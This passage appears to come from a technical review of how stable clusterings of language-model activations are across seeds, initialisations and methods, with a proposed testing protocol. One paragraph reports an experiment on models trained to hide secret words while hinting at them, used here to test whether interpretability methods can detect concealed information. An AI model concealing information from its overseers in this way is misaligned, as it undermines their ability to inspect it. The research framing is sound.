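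Changing the number of components lowers the ARI even when the two partitions are compatible. If one fit has 1,000 equal clusters and another splits each of them in half, the ARI is 0.67, and one-to-one matching leaves half of the 2,000 smaller clusters unmatched. Homogeneity, one of the two scores that make up the V-measure, is a better choice here because it is perfect if every small cluster lies inside a single large one. But very small clusters score well on homogeneity regardless of which points they contain, so the score needs to be compared with that of random clusters of the same sizes.

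Cosine similarity can't meaningfully compare centroids from different networks, because each network has its own axes and perhaps a different number of dimensions. The ARI still works if both networks process the same tokens.

### Mixtures of neurons in the visual cortex

Nellen and colleagues varied the seed of the mixture and the seed of the network separately. They trained networks to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. Each network learns a list of weights for every neuron, and they clustered these lists with an ordinary Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariances. Each point therefore represents a biological neuron, not a token.

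They fitted mixtures with 5 to 60 clusters to the neurons of one trained network, using three seeds for each number of clusters. As the number of clusters grew, the result became extremely sensitive to the seed, even though the data were the same. The dataset contains 54,569 neurons, or about 900 per cluster even with 60 clusters, so a shortage of points is probably not the main reason.

They also trained three networks from different seeds and fitted a mixture to each, using the same mixture seed every time. Beyond about 25 clusters, agreement was even lower than when only the mixture's seed changed. Some of this disagreement may still come from the fitting, because the same seed doesn't give an equivalent starting point when the data have changed.

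Nellen and colleagues developed DECEMber, a method that adds a clustering term to the network's training, pulling the neurons' weights into groups while the network learns to predict responses. For the mouse cortex, this roughly doubled the ARI between networks trained from different seeds. They expected the ARI to peak at the true number of cell types, if there was one, but found no clear peak. They concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum.

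Agreement was much higher for retinal cells, whose types are well established. In one marmoset retina with four labelled types, DECEMber reached an ARI of 0.96 across three seeds. In another with two types, DECEMber, k-means and an ordinary Gaussian mixture all recovered the types perfectly. Clustering can therefore be highly repeatable when the groups are distinct, which makes the low agreement in the cortex more informative.

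The DECEMber experiments also show a risk in using agreement as a target, because a method that forces points into clusters can create some of the structure it finds. When the researchers made the clustering term very strong, the clusters looked better separated in two-dimensional maps, but the network predicted responses less accurately and the ARI stopped improving. They suspect that the stronger term removed real differences between neurons.

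### Predicting which regions will reappear

Rumbelow measured how much the order of the stream matters in Exemplar Partitioning, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on text from The Pile. At each of three resolutions, Rumbelow built five partitions from differently shuffled streams and matched their regions with the Hungarian algorithm. A region's stability is the average cosine similarity between its mean and the means of its matches in the other four partitions.

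Building five partitions takes five times the work, so Rumbelow looked for a statistic that could predict stability from one. The best one tested combines a region's size $n$ with its coherence $c$:

$$D = \log_{10}(n\,c^2)$$

A region's coherence is the length of the average of its members after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the members all point the same way and falls as they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has $D = \log_{10} 250 \approx 2.4$, and one with five members and a coherence of 0.9 has $D \approx 0.6$.

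The reasoning is that averaging more members reduces the noise in the mean. If the members point in different directions, their average is short, so the same amount of noise turns it further. Rumbelow divided the regions at each resolution into fifths by their $D$ and calculated the average stability of each fifth:

| Average number of regions | Lowest $D$ | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest $D$ |
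|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 303 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The rank correlation between $D$ and stability was between 0.67 and 0.69. Size accounts for most of this correlation, since the logarithm of the size alone gave 0.62 to 0.65, while coherence alone gave 0.30 to 0.43. These figures exclude regions that had no match in any other partition, so the true stability may be slightly lower.

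Noise in the means can't explain why even the highest fifth averages only about 0.8. For a region with 1,000 independent members and a coherence of 0.5, noise alone would leave a matched cosine of about 0.997. If the regions in the highest fifth are roughly that large, most of the drop below 1 must come from changes in which activations belong to them. Rumbelow agrees that borders move between partitions, and estimates that this lowers every region's cosine by about the same amount.

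$D$ is therefore useful for ranking regions, but it doesn't show whether a particular border is arbitrary. On an evenly filled ring, all the arcs would have about the same size and coherence, and so about the same $D$. The distance between a region's exemplar and its mean doesn't show this either. Regions with exemplars closer to the mean were slightly less stable. Rumbelow explains that in an evenly filled region, any order produces a representative exemplar, but the borders around it are still arbitrary.

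A mixture provides similar information, namely each component's effective number of points and spread. A version of $D$ for mixtures would need its own test because a mixture's centroids move during training and exemplars don't.

### Large and small dictionaries

The seed also has a large effect on SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. SAEs with about 131,000 directions, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They found the same problem at several layers of three language models. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients depended more on the seed than those that use a penalty to make most coefficients zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations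 but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

A much smaller dictionary gave far better agreement. To sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning by type of reasoning step, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's activations over each sentence and trained an SAE with 15 features on the averages. They retrained it five times from different seeds and matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm. On average, 93.3% of the features, or 14 out of 15, had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886.

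Venhoff and colleagues attribute the better agreement to the small dictionary. This is plausible, but the experiments also differ in the model and in whether they average over sentences, which removes much of the variation between tokens. The matching also compares only directions, so two runs could find nearly the same 15 directions and still sort many sentences differently if those sentences combine several kinds of step.

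Repeatability also doesn't show that a decomposition is meaningful. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for separating the concepts that a single neuron in a vision network responds to. It lists PCA as stable across repeated runs and ordinary SAEs as unstable, but it also lists PCA as the only method that fails to produce units more coherent than the original neurons. PCA gives the same directions every time because its solution is normally unique, whether or not those directions correspond to concepts.

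### Four clusters of failed reasoning

Even a clustering with few groups and few dimensions can depend on the random seed. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) used k-means to form four clusters of problems that language models had failed to solve. They described each problem by three numbers, calculated from the probabilities that models gave to the tokens in the failed attempts. Their main analysis started k-means from chosen centres. To check whether this choice mattered, they repeated the clustering from 50 random starts on 1,625 problems that Qwen3 models had failed. They then assigned another model's 251 failures to the resulting clusters.

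In 42 of the 50 runs, most of the other model's failures fell in the same cluster as in the main analysis. This finding supports the claim that these failures are mostly of one kind, although it did not hold in the other eight runs. It is a weaker result than agreement between whole partitions, because the other three clusters could change a lot without affecting it.

Islah and colleagues also partly tested the effect of the sample. They resampled the 251 failures 10,000 times and found that the share in the main cluster, 82.9%, had a 95% confidence interval of 76.9% to 86.5%. They kept the clusters fixed, so the interval doesn't show how the clusters would change if k-means were run on different problems.

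### Regions in two different language models

Rumbelow compared regions across networks through their exemplars, since every region has one and each comes from a known prompt. The prompt behind a region's exemplar in the first model falls in some region of the second model. That second region has its own exemplar, whose prompt falls in some region of the first model. If this is the starting region, the two regions count as a match.

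Rumbelow applied this to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the activations at the last token of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. Averaged over all pairs of layers, 34.5% of Gemma's regions had a match in Llama. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the figure was 32.4%. But among regions containing only harmful prompts, the share with a match rose from 19% before tuning to 44% after.

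At the layers where the tuned models best separated harmful from harmless prompts, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions had a match. When Rumbelow randomly shuffled which prompts corresponded between the models, about 3 regions matched on average and at most 11 did in 2,000 shuffles, so the agreement is well above chance. But a match requires only that two exemplars lead back to each other, so the other prompts in the two regions may be quite different. Gemma's harmful regions held 31.5 prompts on average and Llama's only 12.9, so many of the matched pairs can't have had the same members.

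### Three initialisations of a mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues made the closest comparison for mixtures of language model activations. They trained MFAs with identical settings from three kinds of starting means: k-means centres, randomly chosen activations, and random draws from a spherical Gaussian. They stopped each run when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps, then measured the distances between all pairs of centroids within each fit.

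| Starting means | Steps until convergence | Average distance between centroids | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means centres | 28,008 | 108.26 | 65.41 |
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 143.76 | 106.18 |
| Random Gaussian draws | 38,880 | 71.92 | 10.33 |

Shafran and colleagues report that starting from k-means gave the best likelihoods, but they don't give the values. They conclude that the random Gaussian start often ends in a poor solution, with centroids all about equally far apart. Starting from randomly chosen activations converged faster than starting from k-means but spread the centroids less evenly.

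The comparison includes no ARI or matching score, so it doesn't directly show whether the fits found the same groups. Similar distances wouldn't have shown it either, since rotating the arcs of a ring changes the groups but not the distances.

The large differences in distance show that the centroids moved. If the centroids of two fits are paired one to one, the average distance between centroids in one fit can differ from that in the other by at most twice the average distance between partners. The averages for k-means and for randomly chosen activations differ by 35.5, so partners must be at least about 18 apart on average, which is about a sixth of the typical distance between centroids in the k-means fit. The calculation for k-means and random Gaussian draws also gives about 18. The standard deviations are large, so a few centroids on extreme activations could account for much of this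 movement, and most of the clusters might still match well.

These runs differ in the kind of initialisation as well as the seed. Two runs that both start from k-means might agree much better. Shafran and colleagues have released their code and trained mixtures, so another researcher could retrain one mixture from a new seed and compare how the two versions assign the same held-out activations.

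## Which claims survive when many partitions fit

The multiplicity of good mixtures supports a sceptical argument about any single cluster:

1. Many mixtures fit the same activations about equally well.
2. These mixtures group the activations differently.
3. The clustering method gives no further reason to prefer one grouping.
4. Therefore, finding a cluster in one fit does not show that it is a unit the network uses.

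### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of the fits researchers obtain in practice. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) distinguishes three reasons why many models can fit equally well. Statistical multiplicity comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. Structural multiplicity comes from the problem itself, such as a likelihood with many local maxima, and no amount of data removes it. Procedural multiplicity comes from practical choices, such as when to stop a fit. More activations might separate two heavily overlapping components, but they would not remove the local maxima or create a gap in a continuous band. But there is little direct evidence for language models, since Shafran and colleagues don't give the likelihoods for their three initialisations.

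The second premise holds for whole partitions but not for every cluster in them. Two fits can differ on thousands of borders and still both isolate closing brackets. The best evidence on individual units comes from SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text only reduced the share of these unstable features to about 8%, so a shortage of data isn't the main cause. If mixtures behave similarly, the sceptical argument is strong for some clusters and weak for others.

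The third premise is the weakest. Celeux and colleagues describe a criterion that adds to the BIC a penalty for uncertain assignments, which favours fits with clearly separated clusters. Researchers can also look outside the fit for reasons to prefer one partition. *Cluster Paths*, for example, chooses the smallest number of clusters beyond which agreement with the network's decisions stops improving. But such reasons mostly settle how many clusters to use, not where to put the borders. If the data fill a ring evenly and each cluster is an arc, rotating the arcs changes neither the uncertainty of the assignments nor the BIC.

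The conclusion follows, but it is only about evidence. A cluster from a single fit may still be a unit the network uses, and other evidence could show this. Recurrence would help but would not be enough. Gurnee and colleagues found ranges of character counts that recurred across crosscoders, but their interventions showed only that the model uses the whole curve, not that it treats the ranges as units.

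### A map can be useful without being unique

The best reply is to accept the conclusion and point out that much of interpretability doesn't depend on rejecting it. One chart of the visible spectrum might have six colour bands and another seven, with borders in different places. Either chart would help someone describe a traffic light or choose a lens filter, but neither shows that light comes in six or seven kinds.

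The same can happen when the true groups are known. O'Hagan and White simulated data from three Gaussians, two of which overlap so much that they look like one cluster. They regard both a two-group and a three-group solution as relevant.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) takes a similar view of language models. In physics, an effective theory deliberately leaves out detail, for example by describing a gas by its temperature and pressure. Physicists judge it by how well it predicts and controls the system. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained an encoder to compress the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, into states of 128 numbers, so that each compressed state makes the next one easy to predict. They divided these states into 64 clusters with k-means, then merged the clusters into 12 groups.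 While the model solved mathematics problems, the sequence of groups followed recognisable phases, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. This description can be useful even if 10 or 15 groups would have worked as well.

Some partitions are not useful maps. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the same clustering to the raw activations, the groups switched at seemingly arbitrary tokens and mostly reflected individual words. Their main evidence for this contrast is a visual comparison of example solutions, but it shows that a partition can fail to be useful, so researchers have to test whether it is.

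A more ambitious reply is that a network has one correct set of features and that suitable methods recover it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each representation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a dictionary of $M$. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly using fewer than $K$ features on every input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features would need at least $2K$ of them on some input. If $K$ is 32, a dictionary with even one feature fewer would need 64 or more.

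Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Larger SAEs also kept about as many broad features as smaller ones while adding narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters only became smaller as their number grew. These results are encouraging for SAEs, although the theorem assumes an exact sparse sum and a larger SAE offers more candidates for a match. They don't support mixtures, because if activations are sums of such features, a cluster is only a region where the same few features are strong together.

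### What nearly constant scores show

Interpretability scores change little between very different partitions. In the k-means experiment on Qwen, the judge's accuracy was close to its ceiling with both 64 and 2,048 clusters. Rumbelow's regions detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.889 with 226 regions and 0.930 with 18,674. The choice of algorithm also seems to matter little. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used several clustering methods to group the contexts that activate a single neuron. A language model could tell the resulting clusters apart about equally well for every method. Its accuracy was 93% for k-means, compared with 50% for guessing.

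If the clusters at each level of the Qwen experiment were equal in size, the ARI between the two partitions would be only about 0.06. But the partitions don't contradict each other, because every small cluster lies inside a large one. Rumbelow's partitions are a better example of conflict, because regions built at different thresholds need not fit inside one another.

This pattern supports the claim that the clusters are interpretable, because the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of the number of clusters. But it weakens the claim that any one partition shows the network's own features. If a judge would score 97% whichever partition the network used, that score is not evidence for one partition over another.

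### Sorting the claims

Claims about clusters differ in how much they require:

| Claim | What it requires | Could another good partition undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| This cluster detects a concept | One cluster that works on new text | No |
| This centroid steers the model | One point with the predicted effect, compared with controls | No |
| This region is about emotions | A coherent core of members | Only for members near the border |
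| This layer has 8,000 features | A reason to prefer that number | Yes |
| This layer has no feature for a concept | A thorough search by several methods | Yes |

Detection needs only one cluster that works, so a second fit without that cluster doesn't refute a detection claim. The risk is choosing the cluster and testing it on the same examples. Rumbelow avoided this by choosing a region for each concept on 144 labelled texts and scoring it on 72 others. A second fit doesn't refute a steering claim either, because the claim is about the effect of moving an activation towards a particular point, wherever the cluster's border lies.

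A region's name is safe to use for its typical members, which are usually the examples readers see. It is risky in claims about quantity, such as "3% of tokens fall in the emotion region", because these depend on where the border is.

Counts are harder to defend because the analyst often chooses the number. Venhoff and colleagues state that the size of their dictionary, between 5 and 50 features, sets the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect. In Rumbelow's method, the count depends on the threshold. Comparisons between counts can still be informative. With the same threshold at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, chat text produced 73 regions, mathematics 62 and code 42. An earlier run with a coarser threshold gave the same order, with 72, 57 and 30 regions, although only the code text had stopped producing new regions when that run ended.

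Comparisons between texts can also survive a change of partition. *AlgoTrace* (2025) takes responses to a route-planning problem from two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 model and describes each response by how often each cluster occurs in it. The pattern of similarities between responses was much the same with 30, 50 and 100 clusters, and the correlation between the patterns for 50 and 100 was above 0.98. The clusters serve as coordinates for the responses, and many different sets of coordinates preserve the same distances between them.

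Claims that a feature is absent are the hardest to support. Another partition may isolate what the first one missed, and no partition is likely to isolate a feature that is always weaker than the others present. In Rumbelow's experiment with secret words, none of the new regions pointed to the word for the two models trained to hide "rock" and "salt", even at the other layers tested. Both models had learned to give hints about their word, so they must have represented it in some form, and it would have been wrong to infer from the regions that they were hiding nothing.

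### Averaging over repeated fits

Instead of choosing one fit, a researcher can record what many fits have in common. Suppose five runs cluster the activations a, b, c, d and e. Three runs give {a, b} and {c, d, e}, one gives {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and one gives {a, b}, {c} and {d, e}. A co-clustering matrix lists the share of runs that put each pair together:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
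| a | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The numbering of the clusters doesn't matter. Points a and b are always in the same cluster, as are d and e, and only c moves. Turning the matrix back into a partition requires another choice, the share above which a pair stays together. With a threshold of 0.5, c joins d and e, and with 0.7 it is alone.

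The full matrix for 100 million activations would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so a researcher has to work with a sample. A random sample of 10,000 activations has about 50 million pairs, which is manageable, but most of 32,000 clusters would have no members in it. Sampling heavily from one neighbourhood, such as the emotions, would be better.

If an evenly filled ring is cut at random places, the share of runs that put two points in the same cluster falls steadily with the distance between them. The matrix then has no blocks, which is correct because the ring has no natural borders. But if all the runs start from the same k-means centres, they may cut the ring in the same places and produce sharp blocks. A consensus can therefore be stable because every run shares the same bias. On Kasa and Rajan's Pinwheel data, keeping only the runs with the highest likelihood would give near-perfect agreement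 on a poor clustering.

Comparing different methods is a partial safeguard. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters tokens by how parts of Pythia-70M would respond to small changes in the training data. Of its 510 clusters, 259 matched an SAE feature, and nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The two methods measure different things, so a bias in either one would not easily explain their agreement, though both could still reflect repetition in the text.

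A Bayesian mixture offers a more formal summary. Its repeated partitions are draws from a posterior distribution, and Sara Wade and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2018 to describe them by a central partition and a credible set around it. They measure the distance between partitions $P$ and $Q$ by the variation of information,

$$\mathrm{VI}(P, Q) = 2H(P, Q) - H(P) - H(Q)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the group sizes and $H(P,Q)$ is the entropy after dividing the points by both partitions at once. The point estimate is the partition with the smallest average distance to the draws. The credible set is the smallest ball around it that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability.

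If the five runs above were posterior draws, the estimate would be {a, b} and {c, d, e}. The partition that leaves c alone is 0.55 bits from this estimate, and the one that puts c with a and b is 1.10 bits from it. A ball of radius 0.55 around it would contain 80% of the probability, and a 95% set would need a radius of 1.10. All the draws in the larger set keep a with b and d with e, so those groupings are secure.

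Repeated runs of an optimiser are not posterior draws, however, and a real posterior for activations would probably be misleadingly narrow. Over 100 million activations, even a tiny difference in average log-likelihood adds up to a huge difference in the total, so nearly all the probability would be concentrated around a single maximum. The credible set would be tiny even if the mixture had the wrong shape and its clusters were poor.

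### Merging, filtering and near-best sets

If fits disagree mainly about how to divide the same large groups, merging the pieces should make the fits agree. One rule merges two components if points from one often have a higher responsibility under the other. For two round components of equal size, 31% of points do when the means are one standard deviation apart, 16% at two and 2% at four. A cutoff of 10% would merge the first two pairs and keep the third separate.

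Merging can join too many components when themes overlap in a chain. If happiness overlaps with surprise, surprise with fear, and fear with danger, a large part of the layer may end up in one group. Merging can also join too few, because responsibilities tend to be close to 0 or 1 in thousands of dimensions, so even neighbouring pieces of one theme may hardly seem to overlap. Merging by distance between centroids avoids this second problem but requires another cutoff. The attractive prior of Beraha and colleagues builds the merging into the model, and the result then depends on how widely the prior spreads the components of one group.

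Another option is to report only the clusters that recur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting the stability of SAE features alongside their reconstruction error. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that stable features matter more. They removed random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features. The unstable sets were four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings far more often (39% against 11%).

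But filtering can discard real structure. Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because many sets of directions describe the plane equally well. The equivalent for mixtures would be a neighbourhood that recurs as a whole while its components do not, which a researcher who checks only single components would miss. Filtering can also keep a trivial cluster, such as one for a repeated opening token, because it may recur every time.

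The broadest approach treats all near-best models as the object of study. Statisticians call them the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. If $L(f)$ is the loss of a model $f$ and $L^*$ the lowest loss available, Parikh defines the set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

For a mixture, the loss could be the negative average log-likelihood. The researcher reports the lowest and highest values of a quantity across the set of good mixtures, instead of a single value. For example, the share of activations in regions about emotions might range from 1% to 4%, and some good mixtures might have no separate region for surprise. Parikh describes similar ranges for how much a model relies on a variable.

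Researchers can list every near-best decision tree when the trees are small. Parikh cites a dataset on reoffending for which over 1,000 trees come within 1% of the best performance. Nobody can list all the near-best mixtures of 1,000 components, and repeated runs find only those that the fitting procedure tends to reach.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is also hard to choose. With 1,000 equally common clusters, merging two that lie ten standard deviations apart lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.0019 nats. If every cluster has a neighbour at that distance, a tolerance of 0.002 nats allows any one of them to be merged with its neighbour. No cluster would then be separate in every mixture within the tolerance, even though all of them are distinct. Reporting how often a cluster appears across these mixtures is more informative, but it requires deciding how much weight to give each mixture.

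### A test for activations

A single experiment could show which clusters in a language model deserve the stronger claims. It could use one layer of Gemma-2-2B and mixtures with 8,000 components, after removing first positions and duplicated passages:

1. **Repeated fits.** Fit ten mixtures by likelihood alone and ten with a repulsive penalty, each with its own k-means start. Fix the strength of the penalty in advance. Fit a few more on a separate collection of text to measure the effect of the sample.
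2. **Held-out likelihood.** Score every mixture on the same new activations. Discard those that fall short of the best by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand, and publish all the scores.
3. **Agreement.** Report the ARI, then measure recurrence cluster by cluster. Two clusters match if the activations they share make up more than half of all the activations in either one. No cluster can have two matches in the same fit under this rule. A cluster's recurrence is the share of other fits that contain a match.
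4. **Random networks.** Repeat the fits on a network with random weights, once with the trained embeddings and once without.
5. **Interventions.** Compare clusters that recur in at least 90% of fits with clusters that recur in at most 10%.

The random networks are needed because recurrence could come from the text alone. In their SAE study, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply when they replaced GPT-2 with a randomly initialised copy, although automatic interpretation still gave high scores. Heap and colleagues also found similar interpretability in trained and random networks, so recurrence may be a better sign of learned structure. Mixtures may behave differently, since repeated words could produce dense clumps of activations in either kind of network.

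The comparison in the last step needs clusters of similar size, because large clusters recur more often and may also have larger effects. But matching by size can leave too few clusters with clear effects for the comparison to be informative. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model that predicts protein structures, matched the most and least stable features by how often they were active and found the two groups equally interpretable. The matching had left only very common features, almost none of which were interpretable. It would be safer to compare clusters within several size ranges and check that each range contains some with clear effects.

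Steering towards a centroid would show whether a cluster's average has the expected effect, but not whether its border matters. To test the border, a researcher could swap activations between pairs that are equally far apart, some within one cluster and some on opposite sides of a border. The researcher would replace one member of each pair with the other while the model runs and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. If the cluster functions as a unit in the network, swaps across its border should change the output more than swaps inside it. If the activations form a continuous band, both kinds of swap should change the output equally.

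Two further controls would guard against clusters that reflect only chance or wording. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) requires its clusters to do better than random partitions with matching properties, and to respond more to prompts that change the method of reasoning than to paraphrases. To test a cluster about fear, a researcher could paraphrase a frightening passage and separately make it calm while changing few words. The activations should leave the cluster only when the passage becomes calm.

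If recurring clusters pass these tests and non-recurring ones don't, recurrence would be a practical way to find units that the network uses. If recurring clusters steer the model but swaps across their borders have no special effect, the centroids are useful reference points in a continuous space. The penalised fits add another check, because a cluster that recurs only with the penalty, or only without it, depends on a choice the researcher made before seeing any activations.
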